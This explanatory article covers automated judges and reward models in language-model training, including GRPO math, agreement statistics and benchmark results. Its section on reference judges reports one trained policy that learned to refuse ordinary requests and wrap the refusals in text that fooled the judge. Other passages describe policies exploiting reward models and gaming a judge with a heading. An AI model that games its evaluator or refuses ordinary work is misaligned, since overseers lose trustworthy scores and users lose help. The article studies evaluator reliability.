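# How reliable automated evaluators must be for model training, and when their feedback stops helping

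## What does an automated evaluator do when a model is trained?

Automated evaluators are programs that score what a language model writes. They matter most in post-training, the phase that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Before post-training, the model has only learned to predict the next word in a vast body of text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Post-training changes this by giving the model good answers to imitate and through trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model answers a prompt, something grades the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make well-graded answers more probable.

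Training a model produces too many answers for people to grade. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers to grade. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), one human preference judgment costs a dollar or more, while one from a strong AI model costs less than a cent. A program therefore usually does the grading, but it makes mistakes, so anyone who relies on it needs to know how many mistakes the training can tolerate.

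Researchers call the model being trained the policy. They call the evaluator a grader, verifier or reward model, among other names. "Judge" is a convenient word for all of them.

### One training step

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) splits a training step into four parts: sampling, scoring, normalization and update. Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 times 24?" The model being trained writes, say, four answers, which differ because a language model picks its words partly at random. Two give the correct answer, 408, and two do not. The judge scores each answer 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. The algorithm compares each score with the average of the four, then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the words of the above-average answers more likely and the words of the others less likely.

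In this step, the policy update uses only the judge's final numerical score, even if the judge is a large model that writes a page of reasoning first. The score contains no correction and doesn't indicate which line of the answer was wrong. If the score is mistaken, nothing else in the step reveals the error.

### Where the scores come from

The simplest judge is a checking program, which compares the policy's final answer with a known solution or runs the policy's code against tests. A reward model is a language model that developers have retrained on preference labels, which record which of two answers is better, until it outputs a single number for any answer. A prompted language model needs no special training. Developers give a general-purpose model the question, the answer and grading instructions, and ask for a verdict. Any judge that returns pass or fail counts as a verifier, whether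 it is a program or a model. Even checking programs make mistakes. Rad and colleagues point out that unit tests miss edge cases and that a checker may fail a correct solution its designers did not foresee.

These judges are used in a few standard training loops. The oldest for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy then trains on the reward model's scores. According to Lambert, the reward model for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern, learned from comparisons on about 33,000 prompts, and the policy then trained on 31,000. So even in RLHF, the feedback during policy training comes from the reward model, which extrapolates from people's earlier comparisons to answers nobody has rated.

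Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) keeps this arrangement but replaces the people who compare answers with a language model. The term comes from Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a model picks the better of two answers according to a written principle. DeepSeek used a version of this method for its later model, DeepSeek-R1. Guo and colleagues had an earlier DeepSeek model compare each pair of answers four times, with their order shuffled, and kept only the pairs with a clear difference in score. They then trained a reward model for helpfulness on the remaining 66,000 pairs.

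Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference labels, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the rejected one, using the starting model as the baseline. In its basic form, DPO learns from a fixed set of labels, so a judge labels the pairs before training begins and does not score the new answers the policy writes during training.

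Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) covers tasks with checkable answers, mainly mathematics and programming, and does not use preferences. During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to give its final answer in a fixed format so that a rule could compare it with the solution, and a compiler ran its code against test cases. Guo and colleagues did not use learned reward models for these reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit such models during long training.

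Most of what people ask of an assistant has no answer key, and rubrics are an attempt to bring such requests closer to RLVR. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, and a judge, usually a prompted language model, marks each criterion as met or not met. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, use the scoring rule of the medical benchmark HealthBench:

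reward = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

A hypothetical rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for urging emergency care, 3 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and minus 2 for recommending a specific dose of a drug. An answer that urges emergency care but also recommends a dose earns 3 of the 8 possible points, a score of 0.375. If the judge misses the dose, the same answer scores 0.625. *Rubrics as Rewards (2025)* treats RLVR as a special case in which the rubric has a single criterion that a program can check.

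### What one wrong score does

How much harm a wrong score does depends on the algorithm that turns scores into updates. Many of the recent experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced. GRPO grades on a curve. It converts each reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The four answers above have rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the mean is 0.5. The standard deviation is also 0.5 when calculated by dividing by the group size, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. This gives the two good answers advantages of +1 and the two bad ones −1. Dividing by the group size minus one instead gives +0.87 and −0.87, and *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice among the things that affect the estimate. The table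 repeats the calculation for a judge that makes mistakes.

| Judge's verdicts | Rewards (good, good, bad, bad) | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake | 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| Fails one good answer | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| Passes one bad answer | 1, 1, 1, 0 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| Makes both mistakes | 1, 0, 1, 0 | +1, −1, +1, −1 |
| Passes everything | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

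A single flipped reward changes all four advantages because it changes the group's mean and standard deviation. When the judge fails one good answer, the update pushes the policy away from that answer as strongly as from the two bad ones. The update still goes in the right direction on average, since the good answers average +0.58 and the bad ones −0.58. That gap is about 1.15, compared with 2 for a faultless judge, so training on such groups would be slower but would still work. If the judge also passes one bad answer, the good and bad answers each average zero, although the individual advantages are as large as they would be with a faultless judge.

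In the last row, by contrast, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. Lambert explains in a walk through the code that a zero advantage leaves the policy unchanged, so it doesn't matter that the judge was right about two of the answers. The same thing happens when every answer in a group fails, and hard prompts come close to this. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) notes that most answers to them score 0, so the model has little to learn from the group.

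When a group's scores are almost uniform, a single mistake by the judge can have a large effect. DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per question. Suppose all 16 are wrong and the judge passes one by mistake. The standard deviation of the scores is then small, so dividing by it gives the mistaken pass an advantage of +3.87, nearly four times what a correct answer earned in the group of four. Lambert describes the benefit of this property, which is that when one answer in a group solves a hard problem, the policy gets a strong push towards it. But the formula gives a rare error the same advantage as a rare success. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division, which reduces the effect of the rare error but also that of the rare success.

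### Why experiments use a model in place of people

To find out whether a judge's mistakes matter, a researcher needs a better measure of quality to compare with the judge's scores. Human ratings are the obvious choice, but they are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) needed so many measurements of such small differences that they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of human raters. It labeled pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels. The smaller models served as judges in training, and the large model then scored the resulting policies. Papers call such a stand-in a "gold" or "golden" judge; "reference judge" is a more neutral name. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the reference judge is larger so that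 the small models can't fully capture its preferences, much as reward models can't fully capture human preferences, which are too complex.

Later experiments use prompted language models as the reference. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, both to label the data for its smaller judges and to score the finished policies. Plesner and colleagues use three leading models from different companies, measure against each separately and average the results. In such papers, "agreement" means agreement with these reference models.

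The design is sensible but leaves a good deal untested. The main gap, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge, is that their setup captures the mismatch between a judge and its labels but not the mismatch between the labels and what people want. Their reference model was more consistent than any human rater, since it always marked the answer with the higher score as better, whereas people contradict each other and themselves. The judge and reference may also make the same mistakes, in which case their agreement overstates how good either is. Plesner and colleagues made a small check on this, in which two human experts reviewed 50 rubric verdicts from one of the reference judges and found no errors. That is somewhat reassuring, but a clean sample of 50 is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 6 percent.

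Liu and colleagues found a worse problem. Some of their policies earned excellent scores from the reference judge, and the researchers learned why only by reading the outputs. If they had relied on the scores alone, they would have counted the experiment as a success. One policy they examined closely had learned to refuse ordinary requests and surround the refusal with text that led the judge to approve of it. This pattern held across the hundred or so outputs they inspected.

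### When the feedback stops helping

A judge may be unable to tell good answers from bad from the start. Youden's J measures this ability as the share of good answers that the judge passes minus the share of bad answers that it passes. In the fourth row of the table, the judge passes half of each, so J is zero. Rad and colleagues show that in their model of GRPO such a judge produces no systematic improvement, however many answers the policy samples. Training on a judge's feedback does not improve the policy if the judge's quality is below some break-even point. A developer can estimate that quality before training by measuring the judge's agreement with human raters, or with a reference judge, on a fixed set of answers.

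A judge that starts well above that point can still stop being useful during training. This can happen when the judge can no longer tell the policy's answers apart. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, most policies trained with the simpler judges, which score without reasoning first, eventually received their top score of 9. If every answer in a group gets exactly 9, the advantages are zero and learning stops. But these judges gave fractional scores, and GRPO scales small differences up to the same size as large ones. Scores of 8.99, 8.99, 8.98 and 8.98 produce the same advantages (+1, +1, −1, −1) as a clean split between right and wrong answers. The policy then keeps changing just as fast, based on differences that may mean nothing.

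The other way is for the policy to find answers that score well for reasons unrelated to quality. This leads to over-optimization, the stage at which the training judge's score keeps rising while true quality falls. High agreement at the outset does not rule this out, because it was measured on different answers from those the policy now produces. To limit this risk in DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues used preference-based reward models only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning. They had found that more steps with these models might lead the policy to exploit them.

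## How is agreement between a judge and human raters measured?

To measure how well a judge agrees with people, a developer has people and the judge label the same fixed set of answers, then compares the two sets of labels. Many statistics can summarize that comparison, and different statistics can rank the same two judges in opposite orders.

Suppose human raters called 900 of 1,000 answers good and 100 bad. Judge A passes every answer. Judge B passes 810 of the good answers and 10 of the bad ones.

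| | People say good | People say bad |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A passes | 900 | 100 |
| Judge A fails | 0 | 0 |
| Judge B passes | 810 | 10 |
| Judge B fails | 90 | 90 |

The reference in this example is human labels, but the same formulas work with labels from a reference judge.

### Pass-or-fail labels

Percent agreement is the percentage of answers that the judge and people label the same way. Suppose people label 900 of 1,000 answers good and 100 bad. Judge A labels every answer good, which it could do without reading them, so it matches people on the 900 good answers. Judge B matches people on 810 of the good answers and 90 of the bad ones. Both judges score 90 percent.

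Cohen's kappa corrects for such luck. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement two raters would reach by chance if each kept their own share of passes but handed them out at random:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

People call 90 percent of the answers good and Judge A passes all of them, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. That equals the observed agreement, so kappa is 0. Judge B passes 82 percent, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.756, and kappa is (0.9 − 0.756) ÷ (1 − 0.756), or about 0.59.

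Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

To work out the expected disagreement, alpha pools the labels of all raters. For two raters and two labels, Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, gives a short form:

alpha = 1 − (n − 1) × d ÷ (n₀ × n₁)

Here n is the total number of labels, d is the number of answers on which the raters disagree, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of labels of each kind. Alpha is −0.05 for Judge A and 0.58 for Judge B, almost the same as kappa. Alpha has the advantage of also handling several raters, missing labels and ratings on a scale.

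Kappa and alpha treat the judge and the person as two fallible raters. If the human labels count as correct, it is more informative to look at good and bad answers separately:

true positive rate = good answers passed ÷ all good answers

false positive rate = bad answers passed ÷ all bad answers

Youden's J = true positive rate − false positive rate

Judge A has a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 1, so its J is 0. Judge B has rates of 0.9 and 0.1, so its J is 0.8.

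Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, explain why J is a natural measure for comparing models. If a share x of a policy's answers is good, the judge's pass rate is:

pass rate = true positive rate × x + false positive rate × (1 − x)

When x changes, the pass rate changes by J times as much. If a policy improves from 50 to 90 percent good answers, Judge B's pass rate rises from 50 to 82 percent, a rise 0.8 times as large as the real improvement. Judge A's pass rate stays at 100 percent throughout. For reporting, Collot and colleagues prefer balanced accuracy, (J + 1) ÷ 2, which gives the same information on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

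Two other common statistics come from the field of information retrieval:

precision = good answers passed ÷ all answers passed

F1 = 2 × precision × true positive rate ÷ (precision + true positive rate)

Precision is 0.900 for Judge A and 0.988 for Judge B. But F1 is 0.947 for Judge A and 0.942 for Judge B, so Judge A scores slightly higher even though it is useless. This happens because F1 doesn't count bad answers that the judge correctly fails, and Judge B has 90 of those. F1 also depends on which label is treated as "positive". If the task is to find the bad answers, F1 is 0 for Judge A and 0.64 for Judge B.

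Collot and colleagues simulated 100,000 cases in which a developer had to choose among three judges. Choosing by balanced accuracy identified the best judge in 75.2 percent of cases, compared with 67.5 percent for plain agreement and 61.7 percent for F1. The simulation drew the judges' error rates at random between 0 and 1, so many judges were worse than any a developer would consider. The advantage of balanced accuracy among realistic candidates could be larger or smaller.

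### When the share of good answers changes

The true and false positive rates each describe one kind of answer, so they don't depend on how many good and bad answers there are. Precision does:

precision = true positive rate × x ÷ (true positive rate × x + false positive rate × (1 − x))

The table shows Judge B applied to four sets of answers, with the same error rates on each. The sets could come from four stages of a single training run.

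| Share of good answers | Percent agreement | Precision | F1 | Kappa | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.80 |

Half of the answers that the judge passes are bad at the start, and almost none are at the end. A developer who tracked precision might conclude that the judge had become much better, when only the policy had improved. One who tracked kappa would see it rise and then collapse. Percent agreement stays constant here only because Judge B is wrong equally often about good and bad answers. Judge A's agreement would rise from 10 to 99 percent.

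Kappa can also be low when human raters agree on most cases. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two veterinary eye specialists who examined the left eyes of 60 dogs to decide which were fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 eyes, or 88 percent, but kappa was only 0.18 because both called nearly every eye fit. When the researchers altered the data so that the two verdicts were about equally common but the number of agreements was still 53, kappa rose to 0.77. Conventional cut-offs for kappa therefore mean little unless one also knows how common each label is.

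The 0.18 shouldn't be dismissed as an artifact, though, because the specialists agreed on just one unfit eye, so there was hardly any evidence that they could recognize one. Kowalska and colleagues suggest reporting agreement separately for each label, which here was 94 percent for fit eyes and 22 percent for unfit ones. They also discuss an adjusted kappa that removes the effect of prevalence and equals twice the proportion of agreement, minus 1. This doesn't distinguish the two judges in the example, since both get 0.8.

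J is hard to measure accurately when few answers are bad. If 99 percent of 1,000 answers are good, the false positive rate is calculated from only ten bad answers, and changing the verdict on one of them moves the rate by 10 percentage points. A test set therefore needs enough bad answers, even if the policy rarely writes them. Training can also change J by making bad answers easier or harder to spot.

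### Preferences and ratings

When a judge compares two answers, the usual statistic is pairwise accuracy:

pairwise accuracy = pairs in which the judge prefers the same answer as people ÷ all pairs

If the order of the answers is random, the better one is equally likely to come first or second, so a judge that guesses scores 50 percent on average. Plain accuracy therefore suits preference labels much better than pass-or-fail labels.

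Pairwise accuracy depends on how the developer counts ties. The 1,000 answers contain 90,000 possible pairs of one good and one bad answer. Judge B passes only the good answer in 81 percent of these pairs and only the bad one in 1 percent. In the other 18 percent, it gives both answers the same verdict. Its pairwise accuracy is therefore 81 percent if ties count as mistakes, 90 percent if they count as half correct, and 98.8 percent if they are left out. Judge A ties on every pair, so the same three methods would give it 0 percent, 50 percent, and no score.

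Such choices can explain puzzling results. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a benchmark in which human experts compared pairs of chatbot answers and could call a tie. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the experts 84.9 percent of the time, but its kappa was only 0.51. They attribute gaps of this kind to chance agreement, but that can't explain all of this one. If the three verdicts were equally common, chance agreement would be about one third, and 84.9 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.77. A likelier reason is that the percentage leaves out pairs the experts called ties, while kappa apparently includes them.

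Ties also matter in training, because GRPO learns only from differences between rewards. Zhang, Li and colleagues (*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, 2026) measure the share of answer pairs in a group that receive identical rewards. For example, if six of eight answers score 0.8 and the others score 0.6 and 0, 15 of the 28 pairs are ties. When the researchers asked judges to score each rubric criterion from 0 to 10 instead of marking it true or false, the share of ties fell in all eight settings. Measuring the accuracy of individual verdicts would not have shown this drop.

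A judge may also prefer one of two equally good answers. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* by showing judges two copies of the same answer. Two judges never preferred either copy in 102 such pairs. But with a strict prompt, one of them picked the better answer, according to benchmark labels, in only 59 percent of ordinary pairs. The test with copies is worth running, but a judge that called every pair a tie would also pass it.

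For ratings on a scale, researchers often use rank correlation, which compares the order in which the judge and people place the answers. Spearman's version, for n answers without ties, is:

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

A Spearman correlation of 1 means the judge and the human raters rank the answers in the same order, and −1 means they rank them in reverse order. Kendall's tau, an alternative, is the share of answer pairs that they rank in the same order minus the share they rank in the opposite order. Neither measure changes if the judge rates every answer two points higher than people do. Such an offset doesn't matter for GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score.

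Mixing answers to different prompts in one correlation is a more serious problem. Suppose people rate half the answers to easy prompts 8 and half 9, and half the answers to hard prompts 2 and half 3. A judge gives 8.5 to every answer to an easy prompt and 2.5 to every answer to a hard one. If easy and hard prompts have equal numbers of answers, the judge's Spearman correlation with people is 0.89, even though it gives the same score to every answer to a given prompt. In GRPO, every advantage computed from its scores would be zero. A correlation for a training judge should therefore compare only answers to the same prompt.

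Alpha also works for ratings, and constant differences between raters lower it. It can treat ratings that are close together as a smaller disagreement than ratings that are far apart, usually by squaring the difference between them. In an example by Krippendorff with four raters and a five-point scale, alpha is 0.74 if all mismatches count equally and 0.85 if larger ones count more. An alpha for ratings is hard to interpret unless the researchers state which version they used.

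| Statistic | Judge A | Judge B | Suitable labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% | Pass or fail, if both are about equally common |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.59 | Categories from two fallible raters |
| Krippendorff's alpha | −0.05 | 0.58 | Categories or ratings, several raters, missing labels |
| True and false positive rates | 1 and 1 | 0.9 and 0.1 | Pass or fail, with the reference taken as correct |
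| Youden's J | 0 | 0.8 | The same, when one number has to do |
| Precision | 0.900 | 0.988 | Pass or fail, for one particular mix of answers |
| F1 | 0.947 | 0.942 | Pass or fail, when the positive label is rare and correct fails don't matter |
| Pairwise accuracy (ties count half) | 50% | 90% | Preferences |
| Spearman's rho | undefined | 0.62 | Ratings or rankings |

### What an average can conceal

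All these statistics average over answers, so they don't show whether the mistakes are scattered or concentrated in one kind of answer. Suppose 10 of the 100 bad answers contain invented references, and these are the 10 that Judge B passes. Its J is still 0.8, even though it catches none of the invented references.

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, found a pattern like this. Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, checked 180 short science answers for ten claims each. Zhu had assembled the answers, so the verdicts could be compared with their known contents rather than with human opinion. The judge was wrong on only 4.7 percent of its verdicts, but nearly all the errors were in one direction. It accepted 10.4 percent of the claims that were missing and rejected 0.1 percent of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist claims accounted for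 25 of the 85 errors. Each claim was checked in about 14 answers, so the judge was wrong on more than a third of its verdicts for those five. Similarly, Usami and colleagues report that a judge met their targets on 485 benchmark items overall but, with the strict prompt, chose the correct answer in only 58 of the 154 that tested precise instruction following.

Shared mistakes can considerably inflate a judge's agreement with a reference judge. Suppose the reference judge has the same error rates as Judge B, so that each is right on about 90 percent of the answers. They agree 82 percent of the time if their mistakes are unrelated, and 100 percent of the time if they make exactly the same mistakes.

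Shared mistakes are common among language models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference was the majority label of 100 people per item. Kohli estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation between two judges' errors)

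Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to only 2.18 independent judges. When all nine agreed on an item, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. Choosing judges from different companies helps a little. In a panel that checked product data, *SynthAVE* (2026) measured an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Even 0.34 is far from independent, so agreement with a reference from another company is also weaker evidence than agreement with an independent one.

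A judge may also agree with people for the wrong reasons. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) broke experts' explanations for their preferences into separate reasons and counted how many of these a judge also gave. One task was to write advertisements of up to 100 characters for a product called Tips. The experts preferred the second answer because the first was too long and left out the product's name, among other reasons. OpenAI's o3 also chose the second answer and gave three of the experts' four reasons. The smaller o3-mini made the same choice but gave none of the four. It based its choice on the emoji and the "Under 100 Characters" heading, and did not check the length.

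The two models matched the experts' preferences about equally often, but o3-mini matched almost 50 percent fewer of the experts' reasons. Even the best of the 19 models matched only about 40 percent of the reasons. A model's stated reasons don't always reflect what determined its verdict, so these figures are only suggestive. But if o3-mini does rely on the heading, a policy could make o3-mini prefer an answer of any length by adding the heading.

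Reaching the right verdict through bad reasoning is mainly a problem when models judge preferences. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that models often choose the right answer from a pair but explain the choice badly, while they seldom solve a math problem correctly through faulty reasoning. A pair has only two possible verdicts, so bad reasoning still leads to the right verdict about half the time.

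### Repeatability and validity

Researchers also use "reliability" to mean whether a judge gives the same verdict when it sees the same answer again, which is different from agreement with people. "Repeatability" is a clearer name for this consistency, and "validity" is a clearer name for whether the verdict is right. Judge A is perfectly repeatable because it passes every answer every time, but its verdicts don't distinguish good answers from bad ones.

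Real judges can be highly repeatable and still biased. Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges. They ran the models at temperature 0, a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's choice of words. Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 for repeatability, the highest of the 16 judges they tested for it. The researchers also showed each pair of answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge would pick the first answer half the time. Qwen 3 8B chose one position about 69 percent of the time, a deviation of 19 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 and a deviation of 12.5 points. Because both judges were so repeatable, running them again would have reproduced their bias.

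A change to the judge can make its verdicts more repeatable but less accurate. When Zhang and colleagues switched from true-or-false verdicts to ratings, repeated calls agreed more often in seven of eight settings, but accuracy fell in all four settings that used gpt-oss-20b as the judge. They measured accuracy against the majority vote of three stronger models, not against human judgments.

Repeatability is still worth measuring, because it shows whether a judge's mistakes are random or consistent. Suppose Judge B's mistakes are random, with an independent 10 percent chance of error each time it reads an answer. Two calls would then agree only 82 percent of the time, but the majority of three calls would be right 97 percent of the time. If Judge B instead makes the same mistakes every time, two calls always agree and further calls don't help. So if two judges are equally accurate on a single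 call, the less repeatable one may be easier to improve.

Some of the statistics that developers report as a judge's reliability don't measure either property. One is KR-20, which comes from educational testing and shows whether the items on a checklist tend to rank answers consistently. It is attractive because it needs no human labels. Zhu calculated a KR-20 of 0.5223 from the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 from the correct ones, so a flawless judge would have scored almost the same. In simulations with the judge's error rate held fixed, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality.

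A judge's validity depends on which labels are treated as correct. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, had the fifth-highest kappa of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, where the labels are experts' preferences, but it ranked twentieth on JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct. Labels can also be wrong, and *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) criticizes earlier audits of judges for treating fixed label sets as the truth without checking them.

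## How closely do judges agree with people, and people with each other?

As of 2026, language-model judges agree with people on many tasks about as often as two people agree with each other. The rate varies by task: experts checking answers to factual questions agree about 95 percent of the time, while physicians applying a medical rubric agree about 76 percent. A judge that matches the human rate isn't necessarily as good as a person, because many studies compare the judge with a consensus of several people but compare the people with each other in pairs.

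### Chat preferences

Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench in 2023 and reported that GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80 percent of the time, as often as the raters agreed with each other. This result made language-model judges popular, but it covers only pairs of answers for which both evaluators picked a winner. If a tie counts as a third verdict, agreement falls to 66 percent between GPT-4 and people, and 63 percent between two people.

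Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, list these results as disagreement rates, together with rates from other papers of the time:

| Source of the labels | Data | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| People | MT-Bench | 19–37% |
| Prompted language model | MT-Bench | 15–34% |
| Prompted language model | Summaries of Reddit posts | 22% |
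| Prompted language model | Chatbot Arena, votes by chatbot users | 22–36% |
| Prompted language model | Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues | 28% to about 30% |
| Prompted language model | Meta's helpfulness and safety data | just over 41% |
| Reward model | Summaries of Reddit posts | 21.3–27% |
| Reward model | Stanford Human Preferences | 26.3% |
| Reward model | WebGPT, answers based on web searches | 34.8% |
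| Reward model | Meta's helpfulness and safety data | 35.5–36.8% |

Gao, Alon and Metzler call these figures noise rates, or the share of labels that are wrong. But the MT-Bench figure for people measures how often two raters disagree, and when they do, at least one of them may be right. If two equally good raters make unrelated mistakes and disagree on 19 percent of pairs, each is wrong on only about 11 percent. The table is best read as showing how inconsistent preference labels were.

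Three years later, the MT-Bench figure has barely changed. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a far stronger model than GPT-4, agreed with the experts 84.9 percent of the time. The most likely explanation is that inconsistent human labels now limit the score more than the judge's ability does.

### Answers that are right or wrong

People agree most when a question has a definite answer. In *RouterWorld* (2026), six experts labeled 150 answers, many of them multiple-choice or numeric, and two experts gave the same label 95.0 percent of the time on average. The judge matched the experts' majority vote on 92.0 percent. It was probably a little worse than a typical expert, because its kappa was 0.84 and the average kappa between two experts was 0.89, even though a majority vote should be easier to match than one person's labels because it contains fewer mistakes. *RouterWorld*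 describes the judge's reliability as human-level because 0.84 equals one measure of agreement among all six experts. Most of the judge's mistakes were failing correct answers. It passed 89 percent of the correct answers, and 98 percent of the answers it passed were correct.

Checking whether a source supports a claim is harder. *FACTUM* (2026) had two people and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model do this for 100 statements. The people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.71, and the model agreed with them at 0.68.

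Some benchmarks use answers whose correctness is already known, so they have no figure for agreement between people. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) usually give the judge one acceptable answer and three unacceptable ones, so guessing scores 25 percent. They checked every mathematics answer by hand, but kept a factual answer only if two language models agreed on its label, so the score for factual accuracy partly measures agreement with those models. The best scores in mid-2025 were 89.8 percent for mathematics, 87.2 percent for factual accuracy, 96.9 percent for safety and 66.3 percent for precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". The last figure is better than it looks, because a judge that wins each of three independent comparisons with a probability of 87 percent picks the right answer out of four only 66 percent of the time.

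The wrong answers in JudgeBench are hard to spot. According to *JudgePanel* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B is right on 63 percent of JudgeBench pairs, compared with 84 percent on the first version of RewardBench.

### Instruction-following criteria

*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges can mark a single rubric criterion correctly. Its 3,486 labels come from language models, so a judge's score measures its agreement with those models. Four models first marked all the criteria for an answer at once, and the researchers discarded the criteria on which all four agreed. The models then marked the remaining criteria one at a time, and those on which they now agreed became the easy set. For the rest, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the four models' explanations, and the criteria on which these two agreed became the hard set. Two people checked 160 labels and matched 85.0 percent of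 them, for a kappa of 0.70.

The best judges reached a balanced accuracy of about 90 percent on the easy set. On the hard set, o3 scored highest at 85 percent, but it had helped make the labels. Gemini 3 Pro reached 83 percent, GPT-5.1 72 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 56 percent, which is close to guessing. The researchers selected the criteria because they were disputed, so these numbers don't describe everyday performance. If 15 percent of the labels differ from human opinion, a judge that agreed perfectly with people would also lose points.

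How developers prompt the judge matters as much as which model they choose. GPT-4.1 reached 82 percent on a mixed sample when it marked one criterion at a time and explained its reasoning first, but only 63 percent when it marked the whole list at once without explanations.

*IF-RewardBench* (2026) compares Gemini 3 Pro directly with human annotators. On constraints that were met, which make up about three quarters of the data, the model is almost as good as a human annotator, with an F1 of 0.909 against 0.923. The gap is wider on unmet constraints, at 0.681 against 0.744. It is widest when ranking several answers to the same instruction, which matters most for GRPO. There, Kendall's tau is 0.609 for the model and 0.755 for people.

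### Medical answers and safety

HealthBench, whose scoring rule many rubric experiments use, includes a check of its judge against physicians. For each case in the check, two to five physicians decided whether an answer met a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed the 60,896 verdicts and found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of the 29,511 cases. The original judge, GPT-4.1, had a macro F1 (the average of its F1 for met and for unmet criteria) of 0.709 against the physicians' verdicts.

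*MeditronFO* (2026) repeated the check with Google's Gemma 4 31B. The model scored 0.698 for agreement with physicians, and physicians scored 0.672 for agreement with their colleagues on the same cases. This comparison is fairer than most because both figures use individual physicians' labels. The paper also shows that an agreement score is a poor guide to how strict a judge is. Gemma scored one model's answers 6.4 points lower than GPT-4.1 did on the physicians' consensus criteria, but appeared more generous than GPT-4.1 on the full benchmark.

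*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japan and tested nine current judge configurations. Two physicians labeled each answer independently, and a panel that included physicians settled their disagreements. The judges matched the settled labels better than the two physicians matched each other. The best judge was Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, run without extended reasoning. Yet about 7 percent of its verdicts changed when it graded the same answer against the same criterion again.

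A judge can apply a criterion exactly as a physician would and still reward the wrong answer if the criterion is wrong. No agreement figure can detect this problem, and the same work gives an example of it. Claude Opus 5.5 told a user with chest pain to call 119, the Japanese ambulance number. The answer scored 0.51 under a directly translated rubric, which still required Brazilian emergency numbers, and 0.84 under the adapted rubric.

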